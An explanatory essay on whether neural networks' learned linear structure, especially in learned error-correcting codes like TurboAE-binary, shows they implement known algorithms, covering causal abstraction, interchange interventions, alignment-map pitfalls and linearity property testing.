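# Checking whether a neural network's learned linear structure is evidence of a known algorithm

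## Learned codes, linear structure and known algorithms

An error-correcting code is a rule for adding redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can recover the message after noise has damaged part of it. Mathematicians have designed such codes by hand since the late 1940s, and since the late 2010s researchers have also trained neural networks to produce them. The rule a network learns is contained in thousands of numerical weights, and anyone who wants to know it has to work it out after training.

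In 2022 Devroye, Mohammadi and colleagues analysed the encoder of a network called TurboAE-binary in *Interpreting Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*. The encoder turns a 100-bit message into three streams of 100 bits each. Away from the ends of the message, each transmitted bit depends on at most five neighbouring message bits. In one stream the rule is exactly a parity, so the transmitted bit records whether the number of ones among four of those message bits is odd. The rules for the other two streams disagree with a parity on 3 and 8 of the 32 possible five-bit patterns, respectively.

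Convolutional codes, a standard textbook family, also compute parities of neighbouring bits. Whether the network has rediscovered one depends on how close the match has to be, and on whether matching outputs are enough or the network must also compute them the same way.

### Two kinds of learned code

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset and, in most designs, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Each number in the resulting list is the activation of one neuron for a given input. A layer of d neurons has a d-dimensional activation space, and every input maps to a point in it.

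A code maps messages to signals, and a learned code is one obtained through training. In an error-correcting code, the encoder maps the message to a signal, a noisy channel disturbs the signal, and the decoder estimates the message from what arrives. In *Turbo Autoencoder*, Jiang, Kannan and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder and a decoder together, with simulated noise between them. One of the resulting codes is TurboAE-binary. The encoder sends N symbols for K message bits, and the ratio K/N, called the code rate, is one third here. The usual measure of success is the bit error rate, the share of message bits that the decoder gets wrong.

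A feature code stores properties of the input in the way an error-correcting code stores message bits. For example, a network that processes photographs might represent the amount of red as a direction in activation space, with redder photographs further along it. Nothing is transmitted, and the network's later layers do the decoding. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, write this as the sum h ≈ x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ, where h is the list of activations, each w is the direction for one feature, and each x is that feature's strength. Only a few strengths are above zero at once.

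Error-correcting codes use more symbols than the message has bits. Feature codes often do the opposite and represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three colours in a plane, where red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A dark red then has the same point as a salmon pink that mixes all three. If at most two of red, green and blue can be present at once, each point again represents only one colour.

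Looking at single neurons can mislead even without such crowding. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two features whose perpendicular directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, so that every neuron responds to both. Reversing the rotation recovers each feature without loss. Researchers therefore look for directions as well as single neurons, mainly with linear probes, which are linear maps fitted on examples to predict a quantity from the activations. They score a probe by variance explained, or R², which is 1 if the probe reproduces the quantity exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature in superposition as linearly recoverable if some linear decoder brings R² to within a chosen tolerance of 1.

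*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. A network can build its activations by adding up feature directions even if a linear probe can't read the features back out. In the three-colour example, an exact linear probe for red would have to give 1 on the red direction and 0 on the other two. But the three directions add up to zero, so the probe's three readings must add up to 0, not 1. An exact linear probe is therefore impossible, even when at most two colours are present and a nonlinear decoder could identify them correctly.

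### Linear over bits and linear over the real numbers

XOR, written ⊕, adds two bits without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. A function f on strings of bits is linear over bits if f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y) for every pair of strings x and y. The linear functions with a single output bit are exactly the parity functions, each of which XORs a chosen subset of the input bits. An affine function over bits is a parity or its complement. Devroye and colleagues allow complements because the network can use either form equally well, and training may produce either.

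A function that is linear over the real numbers must respect ordinary addition and scaling, and XOR does not. In ordinary arithmetic, x ⊕ y = x + y − 2xy, where the product term makes the result zero when both inputs are one. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the best linear fit is the constant ½, which explains none of the variance. The four-bit parity in TurboAE-binary needs 15 terms in ordinary arithmetic, including −8 times the product of all four bits.

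If +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, XOR becomes multiplication, which is a simpler formula but still not a linear one. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to design a feature code for a language model. The features are numbered in binary, and for most features the sign of each coordinate comes from the parity of some of the bits in the feature's number. Any two of the resulting directions are nearly perpendicular. For directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the inner product is at most 2/√d + 1/d in size, which is below 0.045 when d is 2,048. The rule that generates the directions is linear over bits, but the model adds the directions as real numbers.

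Structure over the real numbers can also fail the test over bits. The majority vote of three bits depends only on their sum, which is a single direction in the input space, and equals 1 when that sum is at least 2. It fails the test because it gives 0 on both 100 and 010 but 1 on their XOR, 110, where a function linear over bits would give 0.

A network's set of codewords can be linear even if its mapping from messages to codewords is not. In *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training*, Ninkovic and Vukobratovic (2025) trained a network to send 16 messages as seven-bit codewords and compared it with the Hamming(7,4) code, the standard code of that size. They shifted the learned codewords so that one of them became all zeros, and found that the XOR of any two was again a codeword. The distances between codewords also matched the Hamming code's. These results are good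 evidence about the set of codewords, but they don't show that the mapping is linear, because there are about 20.9 trillion ways to assign 16 messages to 16 codewords, and only 322,560 of them are affine in the four message bits.

Nothing in the training favoured those assignments. Each message entered the network as a one-hot vector, a list of fifteen 0s and one 1, so the network never received the four bits separately. With one-hot inputs, any code, good or bad, is a linear map over the real numbers, because a matrix can store each message's codeword as a column.

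### Three strengths of claim

Someone who reports a known algorithm inside a network may mean any of the following, and each asks for more than the one before:

- The network's outputs match the algorithm's outputs.
- The network's activations contain the algorithm's intermediate quantities.
- The network computes its answer through those quantities, by the algorithm's steps.

Parity is enough to show the difference. One procedure reads the bits in order and keeps a running parity. Another counts the ones and checks at the end whether the count is odd. On the message 10110 they go like this:

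| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Both procedures output 1 here, and they agree on all 32 five-bit messages, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. Testing what a network contains is harder to interpret. The running parity depends only on whether the count is odd, so in that sense a network that counts also contains the parity. Yet a linear probe on the count after three random bits explains none of the variance in the running parity.

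Changing the intermediate value distinguishes a running parity from a count. Suppose a researcher overwrites the value after the third bit. If it is a running parity, the only possible change is from 0 to 1, which flips the final answer. If it is a count, changing it from 2 to 3 flips the answer, but changing it from 2 to 4 does not.

The same ambiguity arises in a working decoder. Any two codewords of the Hamming(7,4) code differ in at least three positions, so a decoder can correct a single flipped bit. It can compare the received word with all 16 codewords and pick the nearest, or compute three parity checks whose pattern of failures gives the position of the error. Both methods return the same codeword for all 128 possible received words. Ninkovic and Vukobratovic report that their trained decoder had the same error rate as optimal decoding on Hamming codewords, and they suggest that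 it "implicitly captures" the optimal rule. Equal error rates are weaker evidence than equal outputs, because two decoders can fail equally often on different words.

The design of that decoder does limit how it can work, though. It applies no nonlinear function before its final layer, and parity checks over the real numbers require multiplying received values together. The decoder can pick the nearest codeword without such products. For words made of +1s and −1s, the nearest codeword is the one with the largest inner product with the received word, and a linear layer can compute all 16 inner products at once. So the trained decoder may well agree with the parity-check method on every input, but it cannot be computing the checks along the way.

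For larger networks, evidence about what they represent usually comes from probes. Evidence about the steps they carry out comes from interventions such as ablation, in which researchers remove or overwrite part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain what each kind of evidence supports, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe on one layer predicts refusal, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Some other part of the network may still contribute more to refusal, and the layer's effect may disappear on new kinds of prompt.

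*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) summarizes the distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". One reason it gives is that a component may matter for fluent text in general, so disturbing it changes the output whatever the component represents. The word "feature" obscures the same distinctions. Mack and colleagues find it used for a direction that an analysis tool returns, a component on which later computation depends, and a property of the data itself.

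Even a claim about what a network's representations contain needs a baseline, which is the score an untrained or otherwise unstructured system gets on the same test. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compared a pretrained vision model with a randomly initialised one and found that probes on the pretrained model scored only about 1.4 times as high.

### Why learned error-correcting codes make good test cases

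Classical codes have explicit formulas, and some of them, including convolutional codes, have an optimal decoder that runs efficiently. An explanation of a learned code can therefore be a formula that researchers can check on specific inputs. They can also simulate as many messages and as much noise as they like, as Le Bidan, Dupraz and colleagues (2025) point out in *How we learned deep learning*. Some of the functions are small enough to describe completely. Because only five bits were relevant, Devroye and colleagues could list all 32 cases and write down exactly what each encoder in TurboAE-binary computes. They could not do the same for its decoder, which takes 300 real numbers as input.

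Three learned codes have received most of this attention.

- TurboAE, the system of Jiang and colleagues, puts convolutional neural networks in place of the component encoders and decoders of a turbo code, a classical scheme that encodes the message both in its original order and in a shuffled order and decodes by passing estimates back and forth between the two.
- KO codes, from Makkuva, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *KO codes*, add small neural networks to the recursive construction of Reed–Muller codes, a family from the 1950s, and to a standard recursive decoder for them.
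- Deepcode, from Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Deepcode*, uses recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on top of a two-phase scheme for channels with feedback: send the raw bits, then send corrections based on what the receiver got.

The papers on these systems use "linear" in both senses. Makkuva and colleagues call Reed–Muller, turbo and polar codes linear, meaning linear over bits. Kim and colleagues also call the Schalkwijk–Kailath scheme linear, an older method for feedback channels in which the transmitter adds and scales real numbers.

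There may be no explanation to find, even when conditions are good for testing one. In a four-year French project, Le Bidan and colleagues hoped to learn coding theory from their trained models, but inspecting the learned polar codes and the trained decoders gave them no theoretical insight. They did find a hidden mathematical structure in a set of signalling sequences produced by an evolutionary search, which led them to optimal sequences.

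Some of a learned code's resemblance to a classical code comes from its design. *Interpreting KO Codes*, by Shekhar, Devroye and colleagues, describes this style of design as a search for the best code among those that resemble a classical family. Jiang and colleagues gave TurboAE three streams and a shuffled copy of the message, so training did not discover these similarities to a turbo code. Its convolutional layers also force the same rule on every position in a stream, apart from the ends. The designers did not build in the parities, however. The layers could have used nine neighbouring bits, but after training they used only five. Of the roughly 4.3 billion functions of five bits, 64 are affine, and one of the three encoders learned exactly one of these. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, although training might favour parities for reasons unrelated to turbo codes.

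## Stating what it means for a network to implement an algorithm

To claim that a network follows an algorithm's steps, researchers must specify which activations correspond to each intermediate quantity and how changing those activations should affect the output. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description fits a more detailed one, lets researchers state such claims exactly.

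### Intervening on the algorithm and on the network

In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. A network has the same form, with activations as its variables. An alignment map specifies which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm and how to translate their values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the network has the same effect, after translation, as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

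In the strict version, called constructive abstraction, each variable has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable, so the grouping is an extra requirement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small hand-built example in which one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. Together they represent the variable "x₁ equals x₂", which is true when the two activations match.

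*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test an alignment on an imaginary network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that the activations at some location L hold S.

On the input (1, 2, 3) the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6) it computes S = 9. If S is set to 9 during the run on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The matching experiment on the network goes like this:

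1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6), the source, and save the activations at L.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), the base, but overwrite L with the saved activations.
3. Let the later layers finish, and check whether the output is 12.

This is an interchange intervention. The copied activations come from a real run, so the network can produce them, but they may never occur together with the rest of the base's activations.

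An output of 12 would be weak evidence that L holds x + y, because the two inputs differ by 3 in every position and the output would also be 12 if L held y + z or x + z. With the source (4, 6, 9), these three possibilities give different outputs. The table gives the output for each source, with (1, 2, 3) as the base. The last column gives the share of all one million base–source pairs for which the output would agree with the hypothesis that L holds x + y.

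| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) | Agreement with x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 | 100% |
| y + z | 12 | 16 | 6.7% |
| x + z | 12 | 15 | 6.7% |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 | 10% |
| x | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 | 6.7% |

Geiger and colleagues require agreement on every pair, and a similar test for the location that holds z. Even if a probe can also read z from L, these tests show whether z at that location affects the output.

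Trained networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap. The score needs a baseline. In the sum network, the base and the source have the same x + y in 6.7% of pairs, so a location that no later layer uses still scores 6.7%. Such a location scores 50% when the variable is yes-or-no, is true half the time, and flips the answer whenever it changes.

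### Finding the alignment with a learned rotation

A variable may not have its own neurons. For example, two neurons in the sum network could hold A = (x + y) + z and B = (x + y) − z, with the next layer outputting A. For the base (1, 2, 3), A is 6 and B is 0, and for the source (4, 5, 6), A is 15 and B is 3. Replacing the base's x + y with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12, but copying A alone gives 15 and copying B alone leaves the output at 6.

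The variable is still present, but it is spread across both neurons. Half the sum of A and B is x + y, and half their difference is z. These quantities correspond to perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Copying only x + y = 9 from the source, while keeping z = 3 from the base, sets A to 12 and B to 6, and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2024) looks for such directions by training a rotation of the network's activations. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates the variable should occupy. For each training pair, the method rotates the base and source activations with the same matrix, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. It then compares the output with the algorithm's output under the same intervention. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation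 to reduce the mismatch and keeps the network's weights fixed. Because training compares only final outputs, it does not directly check that the chosen coordinates contain x + y.

A common test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two decisions. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that the 2024 work found no group of neurons in a trained network that represented these decisions, but that rotating a hidden layer was enough to find them.

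### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

A rotation is a very limited kind of alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not demand one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that there is then a perfect alignment between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

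- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

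These conditions are mild, even the second, which sounds the most demanding. The paper includes a proof that untrained transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second condition if their numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof builds a map that works as a lookup table. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activation vectors in a layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can assign each vector a unique value in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the entire input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

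An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from two runs. In the sum network, the coordinate for S might identify (4, 5, 6) while the others identify (1, 2, 3), which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer, 12. The reverse map sends this mixture to an activation vector that makes the network output 12. The third condition ensures that there are enough such vectors for each mixture to have a different one, so the map stays reversible. In effect, the map does the addition, and the network only turns the vector it is given into an output. A different map would align the same network just as perfectly with an algorithm that starts from y + z.

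The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They trained small three-layer networks on hierarchical equality to over 99% accuracy. When the map was a rotation, interchange-intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two decisions are easier to find earlier in the network. When the map was nonlinear, a reversible neural network of ten layers, interchange-intervention accuracy was close to perfect in every layer and no longer suggested this. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

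Every kind of map stayed near 50% on one algorithm, which copies the first object and later computes the whole answer from the copy. Further experiments suggested that the first object was still recoverable from the activations, but that the trained map was too small to use it.

The second task was indirect-object identification. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models fail at the task even after full training, but the maps still aligned them with the algorithm, though less accurately.

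The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before the model was trained. Rotations scored nearly 100% only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own performance. The nonlinear map scored low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, as one would expect if it had memorised which activations make the model output which name.

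### The dilemma and a reply

In the Pythia experiment, the rotation looks more trustworthy because its score rose as the model learned the task. But allowing only rotations assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which may be the point in dispute. Without that assumption, any algorithm can be made to fit the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

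The assumption is sometimes false. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. A linear map cannot separate symbol from position.

Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. If there is reason to expect that the network represents the relevant features linearly, a linear map may be the right choice. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Research on probes ran into the same problem and did not solve it. Sutter and colleagues admit that the Pythia results incline them towards the linear explanation but that they cannot justify this formally. Their rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these linear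 maps may have learned part of the task.

In their reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the broad definition of implementation. They argue that if a map predicts the result of every intervention on a single network with a fixed set of inputs, it is hard to see what more one could want. But people usually want an explanation to cover inputs they haven't tried, or what the network will do after further training. Suppose that a child solves hierarchical equality for shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the judgements. If the child can tell up from down, it should also be able to solve the task for arrows, which a lookup table built from shapes and faces wouldn't cover.

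This makes generalisation the main test, and linearity at most a rough guide to what a network can easily use. The approach is reasonable, and under it the failure on new names counts for more than the perfect scores on familiar ones. But it doesn't specify how different the new inputs have to be. Holding out examples of the same kind is not enough, because the maps for random networks also passed on held-out examples.

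### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), by a partly overlapping group, shows that restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. Its opening thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but no later layer reads it, so the model behaves exactly as before.

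An alignment map can include a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying a value along this halfway direction changes both. With a suitable map, copying the value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man can change the verb from "is" to "are". This makes it look as if the model used gender to choose the verb, which it never does. The paper's term for such a false variable is "parasite feature".

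Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce this effect under three conditions. One direction must separate the two classes of input by a clear margin. Moving the activations past a threshold along another direction must switch the output. The inputs within each class must also lie close enough together that swaps between them do not switch the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

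The two-neuron sum network is similar in some ways, since the next layer ignores B, yet the rotation needs B to recover x + y. Two descriptions of its activations are both correct. In one, the network has already finished the sum in A, and the intervention brings in information the network had discarded. In the other, the layer stores x + y and z on tilted axes, and the next layer adds them. In 2024, Makelov and co-authors called cases like this illusions, and Wu and co-authors replied that a genuine variable can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues consider a feature parasitic when the map links two directions that are causally unrelated in the network.

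A more worrying case involves Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model has a variable for carrying the one. If so, with 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, copying the source's "no carry" value into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not align this variable, but rotations followed by a linear map on two coordinates aligned it with high intervention accuracy.

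Several checks suggest that the alignment is spurious. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. This is not conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. With the same kind of map, the carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

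The researchers also moved the activations to points all over the plane and recorded the outputs. For subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the addition task, the carry and no-carry inputs were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by plus or minus ten along the other. All the original inputs lay in a region where the answer did not change. Llama may still store a carry variable nonlinearly, but the successful interventions are not evidence of one.

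### Checking internal values as well as outputs

Interchange-intervention accuracy judges an alignment by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a standard that also compares the values along the way. They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps. One function translates activations into the algorithm's values, and another translates the algorithm's values back into activations. An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

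| | Algorithm runs from the start | Algorithm runs a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Its value matches the network's translated activations | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| The network gives the same final output when the algorithm replaces that part | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

The tests that run from the start are meant to catch accumulated errors. A step may be nearly right when given the network's own activations but go wrong when given the output of earlier approximate steps.

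Each axiom allows a failure rate ε, the probability that the required match fails on a random input. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from test inputs and report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The reported ε is therefore above zero even when no test fails, for example about 0.000037 after 80,000 tests.

Their main case is a small transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables has a solution. In their explanation, the first block reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second block test the formula against possible solutions, and the output is "yes" if any of these neurons is active. They describe the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron responds to any solution on a list. The more detailed description uses decision trees, in which some solutions can also make a neuron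 less active.

| Test of the 34 neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values differ (ε) | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Final output changes after replacement (ε) | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The simple lists predict the neurons' behavior less accurately than the trees do, but they preserve the output better, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would choose the lists. Both replacement scores also depend on the translation back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to 2, though any activation above 0.5 counted as active. Without this amplification, ε rose to 0.135 for the lists and 0.249 for the trees.

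The result also depends on when two values count as equal. The researchers tested an existing explanation of how a network adds numbers modulo 113, in which the intermediate values are sines and cosines. It passed with no failures (ε = 0.000335) when two values of the second component counted as equal if they had the same effect on everything after them. When the researchers instead rounded these values to one decimal place, ε for both equivalence axioms was 1, the worst possible score. The first rule ignores differences that never reach the output, which is often sensible, but it also makes the test of internal values less independent of the output.

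The problem shown by the 2025 theorem also applies to the axioms. If every input produces different activations, an unrestricted translation can look up whatever value the algorithm should have, and the translation back can pick any activations that lead to the right answer. Any algorithm with the right outputs would then pass all four axioms. The modular addition test used linear maps as translations, so the result again depends on what kind of map the researcher allows.

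### What to fix before looking at the results

A researcher who can change the map, the tolerance or the algorithm after seeing the scores can make almost any claim succeed. The researcher should therefore make four decisions before seeing the scores, illustrated here with the sum network.

- The class of alignment maps. For example, the researcher might allow only rotations of one named layer, with one coordinate for x + y. There should be a reason for the choice other than a high score. Even within a class the map need not be unique, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so a successful fit does not prove that the variable has only one possible location.
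- The tolerated error, including the rule for when two values count as equal. The tolerance also sets the amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of interventions fail, a researcher needs 299 random tests without a single failure.
- The rival algorithms. These might be adding y + z first, or finishing the whole sum before the layer in question. The test pairs should include many on which the rivals predict different outputs, which rules out relying on pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6).
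- The result that would refute the claim. The researcher could agree to give it up if accuracy falls below 99% on combinations of digits that the map never saw in training, or if the same class of map does equally well for a rival algorithm or on a network with random weights.

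## Testing whether a learned binary code is linear

Testing whether an encoder that turns bits into bits follows a linear rule requires no alignment map, because the message bits and transmitted bits are already the rule's variables. A researcher can encode messages and check the outputs directly. Nobody can try every message, since 100 bits allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ of them. But linearity relates the outputs for different messages, and checking a small random sample of these relations is enough to test it.

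### The three-point test

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published the standard test in 1993. For a function f with one output bit, it goes like this:

1. Draw two inputs x and y at random, with every input equally likely.
2. Compute f(x), f(y) and f(x ⊕ y).
3. Accept if f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y), and reject otherwise.

A parity function always passes the test. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the converse, that only functions close to linear pass with high probability, is the part that needs proof. The distance d from a function f to the nearest parity is the fraction of inputs on which the two differ. Each of the three inputs in a trial has probability d of being one where they differ, so the test rejects f with probability at most 3d.

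The lower limit comes from Fourier analysis. Let F(x) be +1 when f(x) is 0 and −1 when f(x) is 1, and let χ_S be the parity of a subset S of the input bits, also written as +1 for 0 and −1 for 1. The Fourier coefficient F̂(S) is the average of F(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. It equals the share of inputs on which f and the parity agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A coefficient of 1 means f is that parity, −1 means f is its complement, and 0 means they agree on exactly half the inputs. The squares of all the coefficients add to 1.

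The test accepts when F(x)F(y)F(x ⊕ y) is +1. If each factor is written as a sum of parities, the terms that mix different parities average to zero, which leaves

acceptance probability = ½ + ½ Σ F̂(S)³.

Because the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes cannot exceed the largest coefficient, which is 1 − 2d. The test therefore rejects with probability at least d. A rejection rate of 6% would mean the distance is between 2% and 6%.

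The argument assumes that inputs are uniformly random and that the XOR of two inputs is also a valid input. Messages for an encoder meet both conditions, but English sentences, for example, do not.

### Why affine functions need a fourth point

Suppose f is the complement of a parity p, so that f(x) = 1 ⊕ p(x). Then f(x) ⊕ f(y) equals p(x ⊕ y), because the two 1s cancel. But f(x ⊕ y) is 1 ⊕ p(x ⊕ y), so the two differ for every x and y, and the test always rejects. In the formula, the only nonzero coefficient is −1, so the acceptance probability is ½ − ½ = 0.

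For a learned code, where a complement counts as a match, this is the wrong verdict. Bu, Gu and Jaffe (2023), in *Stabilizer Testing and Magic Entropy*, set out a version for affine functions beside the original. It draws three inputs and accepts if

f(x) ⊕ f(y) ⊕ f(z) = f(x ⊕ y ⊕ z).

Now the left side contains three copies of the offset, which XOR to one, matching the one copy on the right. The acceptance probability is ½ + ½ Σ F̂(S)⁴. The fourth power removes the sign of each coefficient, so a parity and its complement pass with the same probability, and only affine functions always pass. If d is now the distance to the nearest affine function, the rejection rate lies between 2d(1 − d) and 4d.

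A researcher with only three-point results can still use them to check whether f is affine. Complementing f turns every acceptance into a rejection and vice versa, so a function that fails every trial is as clearly affine as one that passes every trial.

### Tolerance, and rules that slide along the message

A trained network may follow a linear rule on most inputs and break it on a few. A standard property test must accept every function that has the property and must reject, with probability at least 2/3, every function at distance ε or more from the property. It may accept or reject functions in between. A tolerant test must also accept, with probability at least 2/3, every function within some smaller distance ε′ of the property.

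Devroye and colleagues proved that repeating the three-point test 2/ε times, and accepting only if every round passes, is tolerant with ε′ = ε/18. At distance ε or more, each round rejects with probability at least ε, so every round passes with probability below 1/e², or about 14%. The rounds use 6/ε inputs in total, so at distance ε/18 or less, the chance that any input is an exception is at most (ε/18)(6/ε), or one third.

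This guarantee allows very little error. Every function is within ½ of some parity, so ε can't usefully be larger than ½, and ε′ is then at most 1/36, or 2.8%. A function of five bits has only 32 inputs, so one exception is 3.1%, which is already over the limit. For such functions, running many rounds and reporting the acceptance rate is more informative, because the rate gives both upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest parity. With 1,000 rounds, the standard error of the rate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

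A convolutional code applies the same parity at every position, and testing each output bit separately would not detect an encoder that used different parities at different positions. Devroye and colleagues therefore also draw three output positions i, j and k at random, shift the messages so that the relevant bits line up, and check whether fᵢ(x) ⊕ fⱼ(y) = fₖ(x ⊕ y). If the parities at the three positions are not all the same, this check fails exactly half the time. Their theorem covers convolutional encoders in which, unlike in an ordinary convolutional code, the window of relevant bits wraps round from the end of the message to the beginning. They also extend the result to affine rules.

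### The three encoders of TurboAE-binary

Devroye and colleagues determined the exact rule for each of TurboAE-binary's three encoders, which they call blocks. Let u₃ be the message bit at the same position as the output bit. Then u₂ and u₁ are the next two bits, and u₄ and u₅ are the previous two. A bar marks a complemented bit. Block 3 reads the shuffled copy of the message, so its neighbours are neighbours in the shuffled order. With terms collected, the rules are:

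- Block 1: 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅ ⊕ ū₂u₃ū₄(1 ⊕ u₁u₅)
- Block 2: u₁ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅
- Block 3: u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ ū₃ū₅

Block 1 is the complement of the parity of all five bits, except on the three inputs 00100, 10100 and 00101. Block 3 is the parity of three bits, flipped on the eight inputs where u₃ and u₅ are both 0.

A failed trial on block 1 shows how the test detects an exception. The three inputs are 00100, 00000 and 01000, whose XOR is 01100. The encoder gives 1, 1 and 0 for them, which XOR to 0, but it gives 1 for 01100. Of these four inputs, only 00100 is an exception. If two had been exceptions, their errors would have cancelled and the trial would have passed.

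The acceptance rates below come from enumerating these formulas, not from the published papers. The last column averages over all functions of five bits.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Random five-bit function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that differ from the nearest affine function | 3 of 32 | 0 | 8 of 32 | 9.3 of 32 |
| Sizes of the largest Fourier coefficients | one of 13/16 | one of 1 | four of 1/2 | varies |
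| Four-point acceptance | 72.2% | 100% | 62.5% | 54.6% |
| Three-point acceptance | 22.9% | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Three-point acceptance of the complement | 77.1% | 0% | 62.5% | 50% |

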